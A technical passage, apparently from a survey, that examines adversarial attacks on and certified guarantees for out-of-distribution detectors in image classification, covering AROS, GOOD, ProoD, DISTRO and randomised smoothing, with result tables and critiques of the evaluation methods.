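$$\mathrm{CE}+\gamma_1\|F(r)\|_2+\gamma_2\exp\Big(\sum_i a_{ii}\Big)+\gamma_3\exp\Big(\sum_i\Big(\sum_{j\neq i}|a_{ij}|-|a_{ii}|\Big)\Big),$$

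where CE is the classification loss for ID against artificial outliers. The second term turns training points into equilibria, and the last two make them stable. (The paper prints a minus sign in front of the sum of $a_{ii}$, which would reward positive entries. The version here follows the paper's explanation.)

AROS's theory guarantees that displacements smaller than some $\delta$ fade, but it doesn't give a value for $\delta$. It also applies only to points that are already equilibria, and the training loss encourages only training points to be equilibria. The theory doesn't show that a pixel change of 8/255 moves the features of a new image by less than $\delta$, so the evidence for AROS's robustness is its attack results.

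### How AROS does on the checks

Mirzaei and Mathis attacked both ID and OOD images by running PGD on the detector's own score, with 1,000 steps and ten random starts. The table shows how the AUROC changed with the budget.

| ID data, OOD data | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.2% | 85.5% | 83.1% | 80.1% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 93.0% | 90.7% | 87.5% | 86.4% | 78.4% |
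| CIFAR-10, LSUN | 90.6% | 88.8% | 85.2% | 82.4% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.3% | 72.2% | 69.5% | 67.0% | 58.2% |

These figures are very high. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 at 8/255, the same paper reports 37.8% for RODEO and 37.1% for ATD, and HALO scored 45.5% in its developers' test.

AROS passes more checks than SaGD. Its AUROC falls steadily as the budget grows, though the curve ends at 16/255, far below the budget at which it must reach zero. The same PGD attack left four undefended detectors with AUROCs of at most 4.2% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. ATD scored 37.1%, close to the 38.0% its own developers had measured. Direct PGD was also much stronger than transferred images, as it should be. Three kinds of transferred images left AROS with AUROCs between 82.3% and 84.7% on this pair at 16/255.

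However, PGD was not the strongest attack. On the same pair at 8/255, AutoAttack lowered AROS's AUROC to 78.9% and Adaptive Auto Attack lowered it to 76.4%. These drops are small. AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack, but the paper reports only the combined result, so readers can't tell whether Square Attack did better than the gradient-based attacks on some images.

In one table, AROS's ImageNet results fail the budget check. With LSUN as OOD data, AUROC rises from 68.0% at 4/255 to 69.0% at 8/255. This probably doesn't mean the attack was too weak. Another table gives the same 69.0% for 4/255, so one of the budgets may be mislabelled, and the 1-point rise is smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs, which was 3.7 points.

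### Numerical solvers that mask gradients

A solver computes the path of a neural ODE in small steps. A fixed-step solver uses the same steps for every input, while an adaptive solver estimates its error at each step and adjusts the step size to keep the error within a tolerance. DOPRI5, a common adaptive solver, estimates its error as the difference between a fourth-order and a fifth-order approximation.

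In an earlier study, *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) found that these solvers can make a classifier look robust. They designed ODE layers that are provably stable, again in the sense that small displacements stay small. SONet uses these layers throughout, while SOBlock replaces only the first layer of an ordinary network. Neither was adversarially trained. The table gives their classification accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 for PGD, CW and SPSA. The comparison network had the same basic architecture and was adversarially trained with TRADES.

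| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36% | 61.62% | 24.25% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| SOBlock | 91.57% | 62.35% | 55.43% | 0% | 11.68% |
| TRADES | 76.29% | 45.24% | 44.70% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

Under PGD alone, SOBlock looked better than the adversarially trained network on both clean and attacked images. But CW, which follows the gradient of the gap between logits, fooled SOBlock every time. SPSA, which estimates the slope from the network's outputs on randomly shifted images, also did far more damage than PGD. On the TRADES network, SPSA was weaker than PGD, as a gradient-free attack should be. SONet also failed the check on steps, losing another 37 points when the number of steps rose from 20 to 1,000.

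Huang and colleagues then trained networks with different solvers. These SOBlock networks were larger than those in the first table. ODENet is an ordinary neural ODE without the stable design. The figures are accuracies under PGD.

| Solver | SOBlock, 20 steps | SOBlock, 1,000 steps | ODENet, 20 steps | ODENet, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler, fixed steps | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta, fixed steps | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
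| DOPRI5, tolerance 0.1 | 71.20% | 63.20% | 42.69% | 13.14% |
| DOPRI5, tolerance 0.001 | 63.87% | 46.20% | 36.19% | 7.75% |

The stable design gave no protection against PGD when the solver used fixed steps. According to the paper, an adaptive solver changes its steps as the attacker changes the image, which disturbs the gradients. In one network, the solver's first stop moved from 0.262 to 0.244 during a PGD attack of 1,000 steps. A looser tolerance allows larger shifts. It was also associated with higher apparent robustness with DOPRI5, but not with BOSH3, another adaptive solver.

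The evidence for gradient masking is strong, but the solver may not be the only cause. Each solver had its own trained network, so the networks may differ in other ways. CW also differentiates through DOPRI5 and still reduced SOBlock's accuracy to 0%, so the gradients were usable with a different loss. A saturated softmax may have been part of the problem. A cleaner experiment would be to attack a single trained network with DOPRI5 in the forward pass and a fixed-step solver in the backward pass, as in BPDA.

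### What this implies for AROS

AROS also relies on a stable ODE, which it solves with a fifth-order Runge–Kutta method. This may be DOPRI5, which adapts its step size, or a method with fixed steps. Mirzaei and Mathis call their attack "fully end-to-end" but don't say whether the steps were adaptive or how gradients passed through the solver.

The second detail matters because there are two common ways to differentiate an ODE layer. One backpropagates through every operation of the solver. The other, the adjoint method, solves a second equation backwards in time and often reconstructs the original path in reverse. A stable path is hard to reconstruct accurately because numerical errors grow as it is retraced. A displacement that shrinks to 0.7% of its size going forward grows about 148-fold going back. If AROS's attack used the adjoint method, its gradients could be wrong even with fixed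 solver steps.

The 2020 results do not show that AROS has either problem. They concern classifiers without adversarial training, while AROS puts its ODE behind an adversarially trained encoder. The gradient-free attack SPSA immediately revealed SOBlock's weakness, but adding Square Attack and the rest of AutoAttack lowered AROS's score by only 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

AROS's own ablations show where a retest should look. All figures are for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 under PGD at 8/255.

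| Version of AROS | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.2% | 80.1% |
| Ordinary classification loss instead of the stability loss | 81.4% | 17.6% |
| Encoder without adversarial training | 90.1% | 56.7% |

The second row suggests that gradients can get through the ODE layer, at least without the stability loss. It doesn't show whether they can get through the complete detector. In the 2020 study, long PGD attacks also broke the ordinary neural ODE. The stabilised one seemed to withstand them, but CW and SPSA then broke it.

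The 56.7% in the third row is the most puzzling result. The ODE and the final layer receive only the encoder's features, so feature matching would defeat them however stable the ODE is. Ordinary encoders are usually easy to manipulate, and when ATD used one, its AUROC fell to 2.9%. The encoder in AROS may be unusually hard to manipulate, or PGD may have missed images that would have fooled the detector.

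Running feature matching on both ID and OOD images could distinguish these explanations, and it needs no gradient through the solver. A second test could keep the solver but optimize the difference between the final layer's two raw outputs, since the OOD probability used by PGD can saturate. If an adaptive solver makes the gradients change abruptly, averaging them over slightly shifted copies of the image may help, much as EOT averages over random noise.

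The published results therefore don't show whether AROS is robust to attacks that bypass the solver, because none were tested. Mirzaei and Mathis have released their code and trained models, which should make such a test much less work. Carlini and colleagues report that in a study of defences from 2018, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as evaluating them.

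## Reading a certificate

The published attacks on AROS don't show how far a better attack would lower its AUROC. A certificate proves a limit that no attack within its budget can exceed. But that limit can be too high to be useful, and the proof may apply to a different model, norm or kind of input than a reader assumes.

### Interval bound propagation

The certified detectors GOOD and ProoD both rely on interval bound propagation (IBP). An ordinary forward pass sends one value per pixel through the network. IBP sends a lower limit $\underline x$ and an upper limit $\overline x$ instead, and works out limits for every neuron, layer by layer. For a layer with weights $W$, offsets $b$ and ReLU units,

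$$\overline x^{(l)}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_+\overline x^{(l-1)}+W_-\underline x^{(l-1)}+b\big),\qquad \underline x^{(l)}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_+\underline x^{(l-1)}+W_-\overline x^{(l-1)}+b\big).$$

$W_+$ keeps the positive weights and $W_-$ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. A neuron is at its highest when the inputs with positive weights are high and those with negative weights are low. The first limits are $x-\epsilon$ and $x+\epsilon$, clipped to the valid pixel range. (Bitterwolf and colleagues misprint the second formula; Meinke and colleagues give the correct one.)

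Take an image with two pixels, both 0.5, and a budget of 0.1. Two neurons compute $a=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-0.5)$ and $b=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2+0.3)$, and the score is $g=1-a-b$.

| Quantity | Value at the image | IBP limits | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| $a$ | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| $b$ | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| $g$ | 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.6 | 0.0 to 0.4 |

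The upper limit of 0.6 combines the lowest $a$ with the lowest $b$, but no single image gives both, because $a=0.3$ requires $x_2=0.4$ and $b=0.1$ requires $x_2=0.6$. IBP bounds each neuron separately, even though both depend on the same pixel. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector accepts no image within the budget, but IBP cannot prove it.

This slack builds up from layer to layer, and for an ordinary deep network the limits soon become useless. GOOD and ProoD therefore penalise high limits during training, so that the network learns weights for which IBP works well. A stronger verification method does not replace this training. Another group applied one to ACET models, which had not been trained to be verifiable, and Meinke and colleagues report that the guarantees were significantly worse than GOOD's.

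### GOOD bounds the classifier itself

GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), from 2020, uses the classifier's confidence as its score. Confidence depends on the differences between logits, so GOOD computes an upper limit $U_{kl}$ on $s_k-s_l$ for every pair of classes. The confidence then obeys

$$\max_{u\in B(z,\epsilon)}\max_k p_k(u)\ \leq\ \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-U_{kl}}}.$$

If none of the ten logits can exceed another by more than 0.97, the right-hand side is $1/(1+9e^{-0.97})$, or 22.7%. GOOD proved the same limit for the chimpanzee photograph mentioned earlier.

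For outliers, training minimises $\log(M^2/2+1)$, where $M$ is the largest $U_{kl}$. The logarithm is there because $M$ can start several orders of magnitude above the ordinary classification loss. Even so, Bitterwolf and colleagues had to raise the budget slowly over the first 200 of 900 training epochs to keep the network from giving the same answer for every image.

Some training outliers show CIFAR-10 classes despite filtering. Forcing low confidence around an outlier that shows a dog also lowers confidence on CIFAR-10's own dogs. GOOD can therefore apply the worst-case loss to only some of the outliers in each batch, choosing those with the lowest limits on confidence. GOOD₈₀ applies it to 80% of the outliers in each batch. The next table uses CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, at a budget of 0.01.

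| Share of outliers with the worst-case loss | Clean AUC | AAUC | GAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.9% | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| 40% | 89.6% | 38.2% | 24.8% |
| 80% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| 90% | 81.7% | 51.5% | 49.6% |
| 100% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

Clean detection pays for the guarantee. In the last row it is well below that of an ordinary classifier with the same architecture (84.3%).

Easier tasks allow much stronger guarantees. With SVHN house numbers as ID data and a budget of 0.03, GOOD₁₀₀ had GAUCs of 97.3% to 98.9% against three sets of photographs and classified 96.3% of the house numbers correctly. With MNIST digits as ID data and a budget of 0.3, its GAUC was 99.4% against grey CIFAR-10 photographs but 3.3% against handwritten letters.

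### ProoD moves the proof into a second network

Because IBP has to pass through GOOD's whole classifier, the classifier must be shallow. When Meinke and colleagues tried GOOD's training on CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed below 25%. Their own method, ProoD (Provable out-of-Distribution detector), needs IBP only for a small discriminator with five layers. The discriminator estimates the probability $D(x)$ that an image is ID, and an ordinary classifier gives class probabilities $q_k(x)$. ProoD combines them as

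$$p_k(x)=D(x)\,q_k(x)+\frac{1-D(x)}{K},$$

and its score is the largest $p_k$. When $D=0$, every class gets $1/K$, whatever the classifier's output.

The bound follows in two steps. No probability exceeds 1, so replacing $q_k$ by 1 can only increase the right-hand side:

$$p_k(u)\ \leq\ D(u)+\frac{1-D(u)}{K}=\frac1K+\frac{K-1}{K}D(u).$$

This expression grows with $D(u)$, so IBP's upper limit $\overline D(z)$ can take the place of $D(u)$ for every $u$ in the budget:

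$$\max_{u\in B(z,\epsilon)}h(u)\ \leq\ \frac1K+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\overline D(z).$$

With ten classes and a discriminator output of at most 0.2, the confidence is at most $0.1+0.9\times0.2=0.28$. This bound doesn't depend on the classifier, so even an attacker who completely controlled the classifier's output couldn't push the confidence above 28%. ProoD can therefore use any classifier, and its CIFAR-10 accuracy of 94.99% is almost the same as an ordinary ResNet-18's (95.01%).

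Write $g$ for the discriminator's raw output, with $D=1/(1+e^{-g})$, and $\overline g$ for its IBP limit. Training minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_i\log\big(1+e^{-g(x_i)}\big)+\frac1M\sum_j\log\big(1+e^{\overline g(z_j)}\big),$$

which asks for a high output on unaltered ID images and a low upper limit around outliers. Meinke and colleagues then freeze the discriminator and train the classifier through the combined output. They also tried simply joining the discriminator to a finished classifier. This adds a certificate to an existing system without retraining it, but usually a weaker one. On Restricted ImageNet, which contains nine groups of animals, the GAUC against flowers was then 50.1% instead of 57.5%.

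The loss weighs ID images and worst-case outliers equally, which keeps $D$ low even for many ID images and hurts clean detection. Meinke and colleagues therefore add a constant $\Delta$ to $g$ before training the classifier. If $g$ were a perfect estimate, $\Delta=3$ would correspond to assuming 20 times as many ID inputs per OOD input as before. The shift also weakens the certificate by raising its upper limits. With $\Delta=3$, a limit of 0.2 on $D$ becomes 0.83, and the confidence bound rises from 28% to 85%.

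They tried whole-number shifts from 0 to 6 and kept those with better clean detection on the training outliers than Outlier Exposure, the usual uncertified method. From these they chose the shift with the highest GAUC, which put clean detection ahead of the strength of ProoD's certificate.

### Whether the guarantees hold under attack

An attack cannot violate a correctly proven and implemented bound, but it can reveal a mistake in the proof or its code, and it can help measure how loose the bound is. The AAUC was never below the GAUC on any of the twelve combinations of ID and OOD data, so ProoD's certificate held. The bound was also tight on the main test sets, where the attack ensemble came within 1.4 points of it.

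The next table compares ProoD with versions of GOOD that Meinke and colleagues retrained on the same outliers. CIFAR-10 is the ID data, and each cell gives the clean AUC, the GAUC and the AAUC in percent. Classification accuracy was 87.4% for GOOD₈₀, 87.0% for GOOD₁₀₀ and 95.0% for ProoD.

| OOD data | GOOD₈₀ | GOOD₁₀₀ | ProoD's discriminator alone | ProoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 76.7 / 47.1 / 57.1 | 67.8 / 48.1 / 49.7 | 62.9 / 57.1 / 57.8 | 89.8 / 46.1 / 46.8 |
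| SVHN | 90.8 / 43.4 / 76.8 | 62.6 / 34.9 / 36.3 | 72.6 / 65.6 / 66.4 | 98.3 / 53.3 / 54.1 |
| LSUN classrooms | 97.4 / 70.6 / 93.6 | 84.9 / 74.6 / 75.6 | 78.1 / 71.5 / 72.3 | 100.0 / 58.3 / 59.7 |
| Smoothed noise | 96.2 / 72.9 / 89.9 | 87.0 / 76.1 / 78.1 | 59.2 / 49.7 / 50.4 | 99.9 / 38.2 / 38.8 |

GOOD₈₀ looks much better than ProoD under attack, though its accuracy is about 7.6 points lower. Part of that lead is probably an artefact of the attack. Meinke and colleagues suspected that GOOD's confidence is harder to optimise, and an older result supports them. On the released GOOD₈₀ model, with CIFAR-100 as OOD data, their ensemble of attacks lowered the AAUC only to 63.9%. Bitterwolf and colleagues had already reported 48.2%, using APGD and images transferred from other models. The two papers' GAUCs agree closely, at 42.5% and 42.3%. The ensemble, though strong, apparently left the AAUC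 about 16 points too high. The wide gap between its AAUC and the GAUC was a sign that the attack might be too weak.

ProoD's own wide gap is on uniform noise, where its GAUC is 35.0% and its AAUC is 94.7%. The discriminator alone scores 46.7% on both measures there, so the gap must come from replacing $q_k$ by 1, not from IBP. Either the classifier's confidence stays low around noise, or the attack couldn't find the images that raise it. On the main test sets, the bound is nearly exact, which is possible only if the attack drives the classifier's confidence close to 1. Detection under attack on those sets therefore depends almost entirely on the discriminator.

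### How little the guarantees promise

A bound can be tight and still guarantee little. ProoD's GAUC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN is 53.3%, barely better than chance. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, its GAUCs are 17.3% against CIFAR-10, 19.7% against SVHN, 22.5% against classrooms and 9.0% against smoothed noise. The attacks came within 0.6 points of all four of these bounds. Together, the proof and the attacks establish that an informed attacker can make most OOD images score above most CIFAR-100 images.

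The shift explains much of this. For CIFAR-100, $\Delta=5$ raises a limit of 0.2 on $D$ to 0.974. An ID image must therefore have more than 97% confidence to count as correctly ranked, and a classifier with 100 classes and 77% accuracy often has lower confidence. The discriminator alone does better on all four sets, with GAUCs of 52.1%, 58.2%, 66.9% and 26.4%, but it performs poorly on unaltered images.

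At a fixed threshold, the guarantee practically disappears. Guaranteed FPR95 is the share of OOD images whose proved upper limit on the score is at or above the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

| ID data | OOD data | ProoD, clean | ProoD, guaranteed | Discriminator, clean | Discriminator, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 48.0% | 99.9% | 83.9% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 9.1% | 100.0% | 76.9% | 84.9% |
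| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 37.6% | 100.0% | 91.3% | 92.8% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 0.5% | 100.0% | 51.0% | 67.8% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Cars | 0.0% | 100.0% | 51.7% | 63.7% |

ProoD's guaranteed FPR95 was between 99.9% and 100% on all twelve main combinations. Meinke and colleagues write that no current method gives non-trivial bounds on this quantity. Their discriminator is a partial exception, since it provably rejects 36.3% of car pictures at its threshold. A system could check both the discriminator's score and ProoD's, and reject an image if either is too low. It would keep the discriminator's guarantee and ProoD's clean detection, but accept at least 90% of ID images instead of 95%.

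A low GAUC doesn't always mean a weak detector, as we saw earlier with the adversarially trained classifier, whose GAUC was 0. When Meinke and colleagues joined their discriminator to that classifier, the GAUC against CIFAR-100 was 14.3%, but the AAUC was 75.6%, far above ProoD's 46.8%. The combined detector's true worst-case AUC could be anywhere between 14.3% and 75.6%, so nobody can yet say whether it is more robust than ProoD.

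### Certificates from random noise

IBP needs a network that someone has trained for it. Randomised smoothing works with any network $F$ whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. It replaces $F$ with an average over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$G(x)=\mathbb E_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[F(x+\delta)\big].$$

An average of this kind cannot change abruptly, because the noisy copies of two nearby images largely overlap. Franco and colleagues, who introduced the detector DISTRO in 2023, prove that its slope in the $\ell_2$ norm is at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$. A perturbation of length $r$ therefore raises a smoothed confidence $p$ to at most

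$$p+\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac r\sigma .$$

For Gaussian noise there is also a tighter bound, $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+r/\sigma\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The bound depends on the network only through $p$. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this property "black-box" and says it lets smoothing be applied to any classifier without modification.

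With $\sigma=0.12$, $p=0.15$ and $r=0.05$, the first bound is 0.48 and the second is 0.27. On a 32-by-32 colour image, an $\ell_2$ length of 0.05 spread evenly is about a quarter of one brightness step per pixel. Covering ProoD's budget of 0.01 per pixel requires $r=0.554$, which raises the second bound to 0.9998, too high to be useful. More noise would lower the bound, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 already cut ROSS's clean AUROC to 58.8%.

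Many smoothing certificates guarantee only that the predicted class won't change. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) distinguishes these "binary" certificates from confidence certificates, which bound the probability. An OOD detector needs a confidence certificate, because an image whose class provably stays "dog" may still go from 51% confidence to 99%.

Smoothing can also give a proof for the median, the central statistic in ROSS. The proof uses the share of noisy copies whose score exceeds a threshold $t$. This share is an average of zeros and ones, so the tighter bound applies. If the share is at most $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$, a perturbation of length $r$ can raise it to at most $\Phi(-r/\sigma+r/\sigma)=1/2$, so the median stays at or below $t$. For $r=\sigma$, this guarantee holds if at most 15.9% of the copies score above $t$ before the perturbation.

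ROSS uses too few copies for a useful proof. Even if all 25 score below $t$, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that fewer than 24.1% of all possible copies exceed it. With ROSS's noise, this bound certifies an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.07, or about a third of a brightness step per pixel. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* claims only "empirical resistance" for its median.

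### DISTRO and the model its certificates cover

DISTRO puts a diffusion denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of ProoD's classifier and keeps ProoD's discriminator. The denoiser runs for a single step because repeated steps would destroy information about the image. The two kinds of guarantee that Franco and colleagues report for this system cover different models.

The per-pixel guarantee comes from ProoD's discriminator alone. It holds for the combined system whatever the denoiser does, because the bound allows for any classifier output. The $\ell_2$ guarantee covers only the smoothed model $G$, so an operator who wants it has to run the network on thousands of noisy copies of every input and average the results.

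In practice $G$ is an estimate too. Franco and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a failure probability of 0.001. If the bounds for 1,000 images each fail independently with exactly that probability, the chance that all of them hold is only 37%. Lowering the failure probability to one in a million would raise that chance to 99.9%, and by Hoeffding's inequality the margin of error on the smoothed confidence would grow only from about 0.019 to 0.026. The limit has to use the upper end of that margin, whereas a certificate for the predicted class uses the lower end.

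The $\ell_2$ GAUCs that Franco and colleagues print are not guarantees in the sense used so far. They do not fix a radius. Each image gets its own, $r=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, and the score becomes

$$p+\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

for ID and OOD images alike. Images with $p\leq1/2$ get a score of 0. The formula rises with $p$, so it leaves the ranking of the other images unchanged. The result is in effect the clean AUC of the smoothed classifier, with all images below 50% confidence tied at the bottom. An OOD image with $p=0.49$ counts as safely rejected, although a small perturbation might carry it past 50%. At the other end, $p=0.9$ gives a "limit" of 1.92 on a probability.

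This would explain why ATOM, which collapsed under strong attacks, has an $\ell_2$ GAUC of 97.2% in the CIFAR-10 comparison by Franco and colleagues, close to its clean AUC of 98.8%. A real $\ell_2$ GAUC would use one fixed radius, the unchanged ID scores and the upper bound for every OOD image. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that their $\ell_2$ and per-pixel figures are not comparable. A second comparison in their paper lists a per-pixel GAUC of 97.63% and an AAUC of 62.79% for ATOM. GAUC is a lower bound and AAUC is an upper bound on the same quantity, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

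The per-pixel results are easier to interpret. They are averages over several OOD sets at a budget of 0.01.

| ID data | Models | ProoD, GAUC | DISTRO, GAUC | ProoD, AAUC | DISTRO, AAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Released | 59.6% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Retrained | 63.4% | 59.9% | 64.6% | 71.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Released | 37.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Retrained | 37.7% | 29.7% | 49.2% | 51.9% |

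The denoiser improved empirical results but never the guarantee, and the improvement was much smaller for the retrained models. Franco and colleagues observe that the denoiser's randomness makes standard attacks much less effective. They took their attack settings from the ProoD paper, where there was no randomness to average over, so DISTRO's AAUCs need to be retested with gradients averaged over the noise.

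### Certified detection in 2025 and 2026

Newer certificates mostly address related problems. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) uses smoothing to certify anomaly detection in time series. It measures the perturbation budget with a distance that allows for stretching in time, so the budget has no direct equivalent for images.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) deals with altered ID images. A successful attack within an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$ changes the image's predicted class, so the altered image must lie within $\epsilon$ of a class boundary. A detector that flags every image that might be that close catches every such attack. The proof needs a network whose steepest possible slope is known exactly. In one test on such a network, the detector also flagged 31.5% of clean images. It would not flag an OOD image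 far from any class boundary.

In a third example, the certificate held while detection collapsed. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies detectors that keep updating on the data they receive, and certifies their false alarm rate against contaminated data. In a stress test, an attacker moved the features of OOD inputs partway towards the nearest ID example.

| Share of the distance moved | False alarms on ID inputs | OOD inputs detected |
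|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 61.5% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 21.6% |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| 0.75 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

As the theory predicts, the false alarm rate never rose. But the certificate does not cover missed detections, and in the last row the detector flags in-distribution inputs about ten times as often as out-of-distribution inputs.

Unlike GOOD and ProoD, none of these gives a bound on an image's OOD score under a per-pixel budget. It is unclear whether anyone has since published a better guarantee of that kind.

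### What can void or shrink a certificate

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that today's certificates "may provide more security theater than actual security". They write mainly about classifiers, and the certificates of GOOD and ProoD are better than security theater as a way to measure a detector. But anyone who wants to rely on one in a running system should check five things.

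- Rounding. IBP's formulas assume exact arithmetic, while computers round every result. In ProoD's CIFAR discriminator, one layer adds up 16,384 products per neuron. With 32-bit numbers, the worst-case error is about 0.1% of the sum of their absolute values, although real errors are usually far smaller. A strict proof rounds every upper limit up and every lower limit down, which the formulas leave out. This hardly matters for a GAUC, but it can matter for one image close to the threshold. Cullen and colleagues point to differential privacy, a way of protecting personal data with random noise, where researchers have developed attacks on floating-point arithmetic.
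- Preprocessing outside the proof. The budget applies to the numbers that enter the certified network. If the software first doubles the contrast, a certificate for 0.01 covers changes of only 0.005 in the original picture. Shrinking a picture by averaging blocks of pixels is harmless, because an average never changes by more than its largest component. Sharpening can amplify a change.
- A different norm. For an image with $d$ values, an $\ell_2$ radius of $r$ guarantees only $r/\sqrt d$ per pixel, so the radius of 0.25 in the earlier example comes to 0.0045, just over one brightness step. In the other direction, a per-pixel certificate for 0.01 guarantees an $\ell_2$ radius of only 0.01. An earlier OOD detector, CCU, has proofs in a rescaled $\ell_2$ distance. When Bitterwolf and colleagues converted them to a per-pixel budget, the confidence limits exceeded the highest confidence on any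 ID test image, even for uniform noise. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) prints $\ell_2$ certificates beside per-feature attacks of the same numeric size, and rightly warns that the comparison is not a proof.
- ID inputs. ProoD's certificate does not stop an attacker from getting ID images rejected or misclassified. Franco and colleagues measured an accuracy of 2.7% for ProoD on CIFAR-10 images attacked at 2/255. The discriminator cannot help here. However high $D$ is, the combined confidence can fall to $1/K$ if the classifier becomes unsure, so a guarantee for ID images would need a certified classifier.
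- Averages. A GAUC of 53.3% describes a set of test images and makes no promise about the next one. The bounds also start from the unaltered image, which a running system never sees if an attacker has changed it. Cullen and colleagues make the same point about classifiers, where a certificate can exist for a clean image and for an attacked one. A detector could avoid the problem by accepting an image only if it can prove that every image within the budget would also pass. The unaltered original is one of those images, so an attack could then succeed only where the original would have passed the ordinary threshold anyway. That takes a lower limit on the score, and ProoD's construction gives none above $1/K$.

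## Testing outside the certified region

ProoD's certificate covers pixel changes of up to 0.01. An attacker can also make larger changes, blur the image, rotate it, or start from something unlike any photograph. Tests of these attacks show how much detection worsens where the proof no longer applies. They also raise the question of how far an OOD image can change before it stops being OOD, which rarely matters when the changes are small.

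### A larger budget of the same kind

IBP can compute upper bounds for any budget, not only the one used in training. Meinke and colleagues trained ProoD at 0.01 and then recomputed its bounds at 8/255, a budget about three times as large. The new bounds are still proven, but ProoD was not trained to keep them tight at this budget.

| ID data | OOD data | GAUC at 0.01 | GAUC at 8/255 | AAUC at 8/255 |
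|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 46.1% | 39.2% | 41.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 53.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN classrooms | 58.3% | 50.2% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothed noise | 38.2% | 30.4% | 30.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 17.3% | 13.7% | 14.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 19.7% | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN classrooms | 22.5% | 18.1% | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Smoothed noise | 9.0% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
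| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 57.5% | 42.8% | 45.0% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Cars | 65.7% | 56.0% | 58.7% |

On CIFAR-10, tripling the budget lowers ProoD's guaranteed AUC by 6 to 8 points. The decline is gentle, but the guaranteed AUC was already low, and only the classroom result is still provably better than chance, by 0.2 points. At a fixed threshold, the guarantee could hardly get worse, because ProoD's guaranteed FPR95 was already close to 100% at a budget of 0.01.

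ATOM and ACET did much worse on CIFAR-10. Meinke and colleagues had retrained both at a perturbation radius of 0.01, the same as ProoD. At 8/255, ATOM's AAUC was at most 9.6% and ACET's was at most 3.8%. The comparison is closer on CIFAR-100, where ATOM's AAUCs range from 10.4% to 23.5% and ProoD's guarantee exceeds them on two of the four OOD sets.

On each of three OOD sets in the CIFAR-100 results, the AAUC of ACET and of two undefended classifiers does not change between the two budgets, to one decimal. This looks odd, and the figures may be copies from the earlier table. All of them are below 3%, so an error would not change the conclusion.

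IBP takes little more time than an ordinary forward pass, so a paper with a certified detector could easily include a plot of its GAUC against the budget. Readers would then see where the GAUC drops below 50%.

### Corruptions, alone and combined with pixel attacks

Chen and colleagues also tested ATOM with the corruption attack they used on ODIN. This attack makes 75 corrupted copies of each input (15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths) and keeps the highest-scoring one. In a combined attack, they ran PGD within 8/255 of that copy. The table gives AUROCs averaged over six OOD sets.

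| ID data | Detector | Clean | Worst corruption | Pixel attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier Exposure | 98.82% | 90.66% | 0.34% | 0.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | CCU | 98.92% | 89.38% | 0.35% | 0.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | ACET | 97.67% | 88.43% | 78.05% | 53.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 99.20% | 95.29% | 88.94% | 86.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier Exposure | 88.05% | 45.01% | 0.94% | 0.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | CCU | 90.95% | 48.34% | 0.75% | 0.48% |
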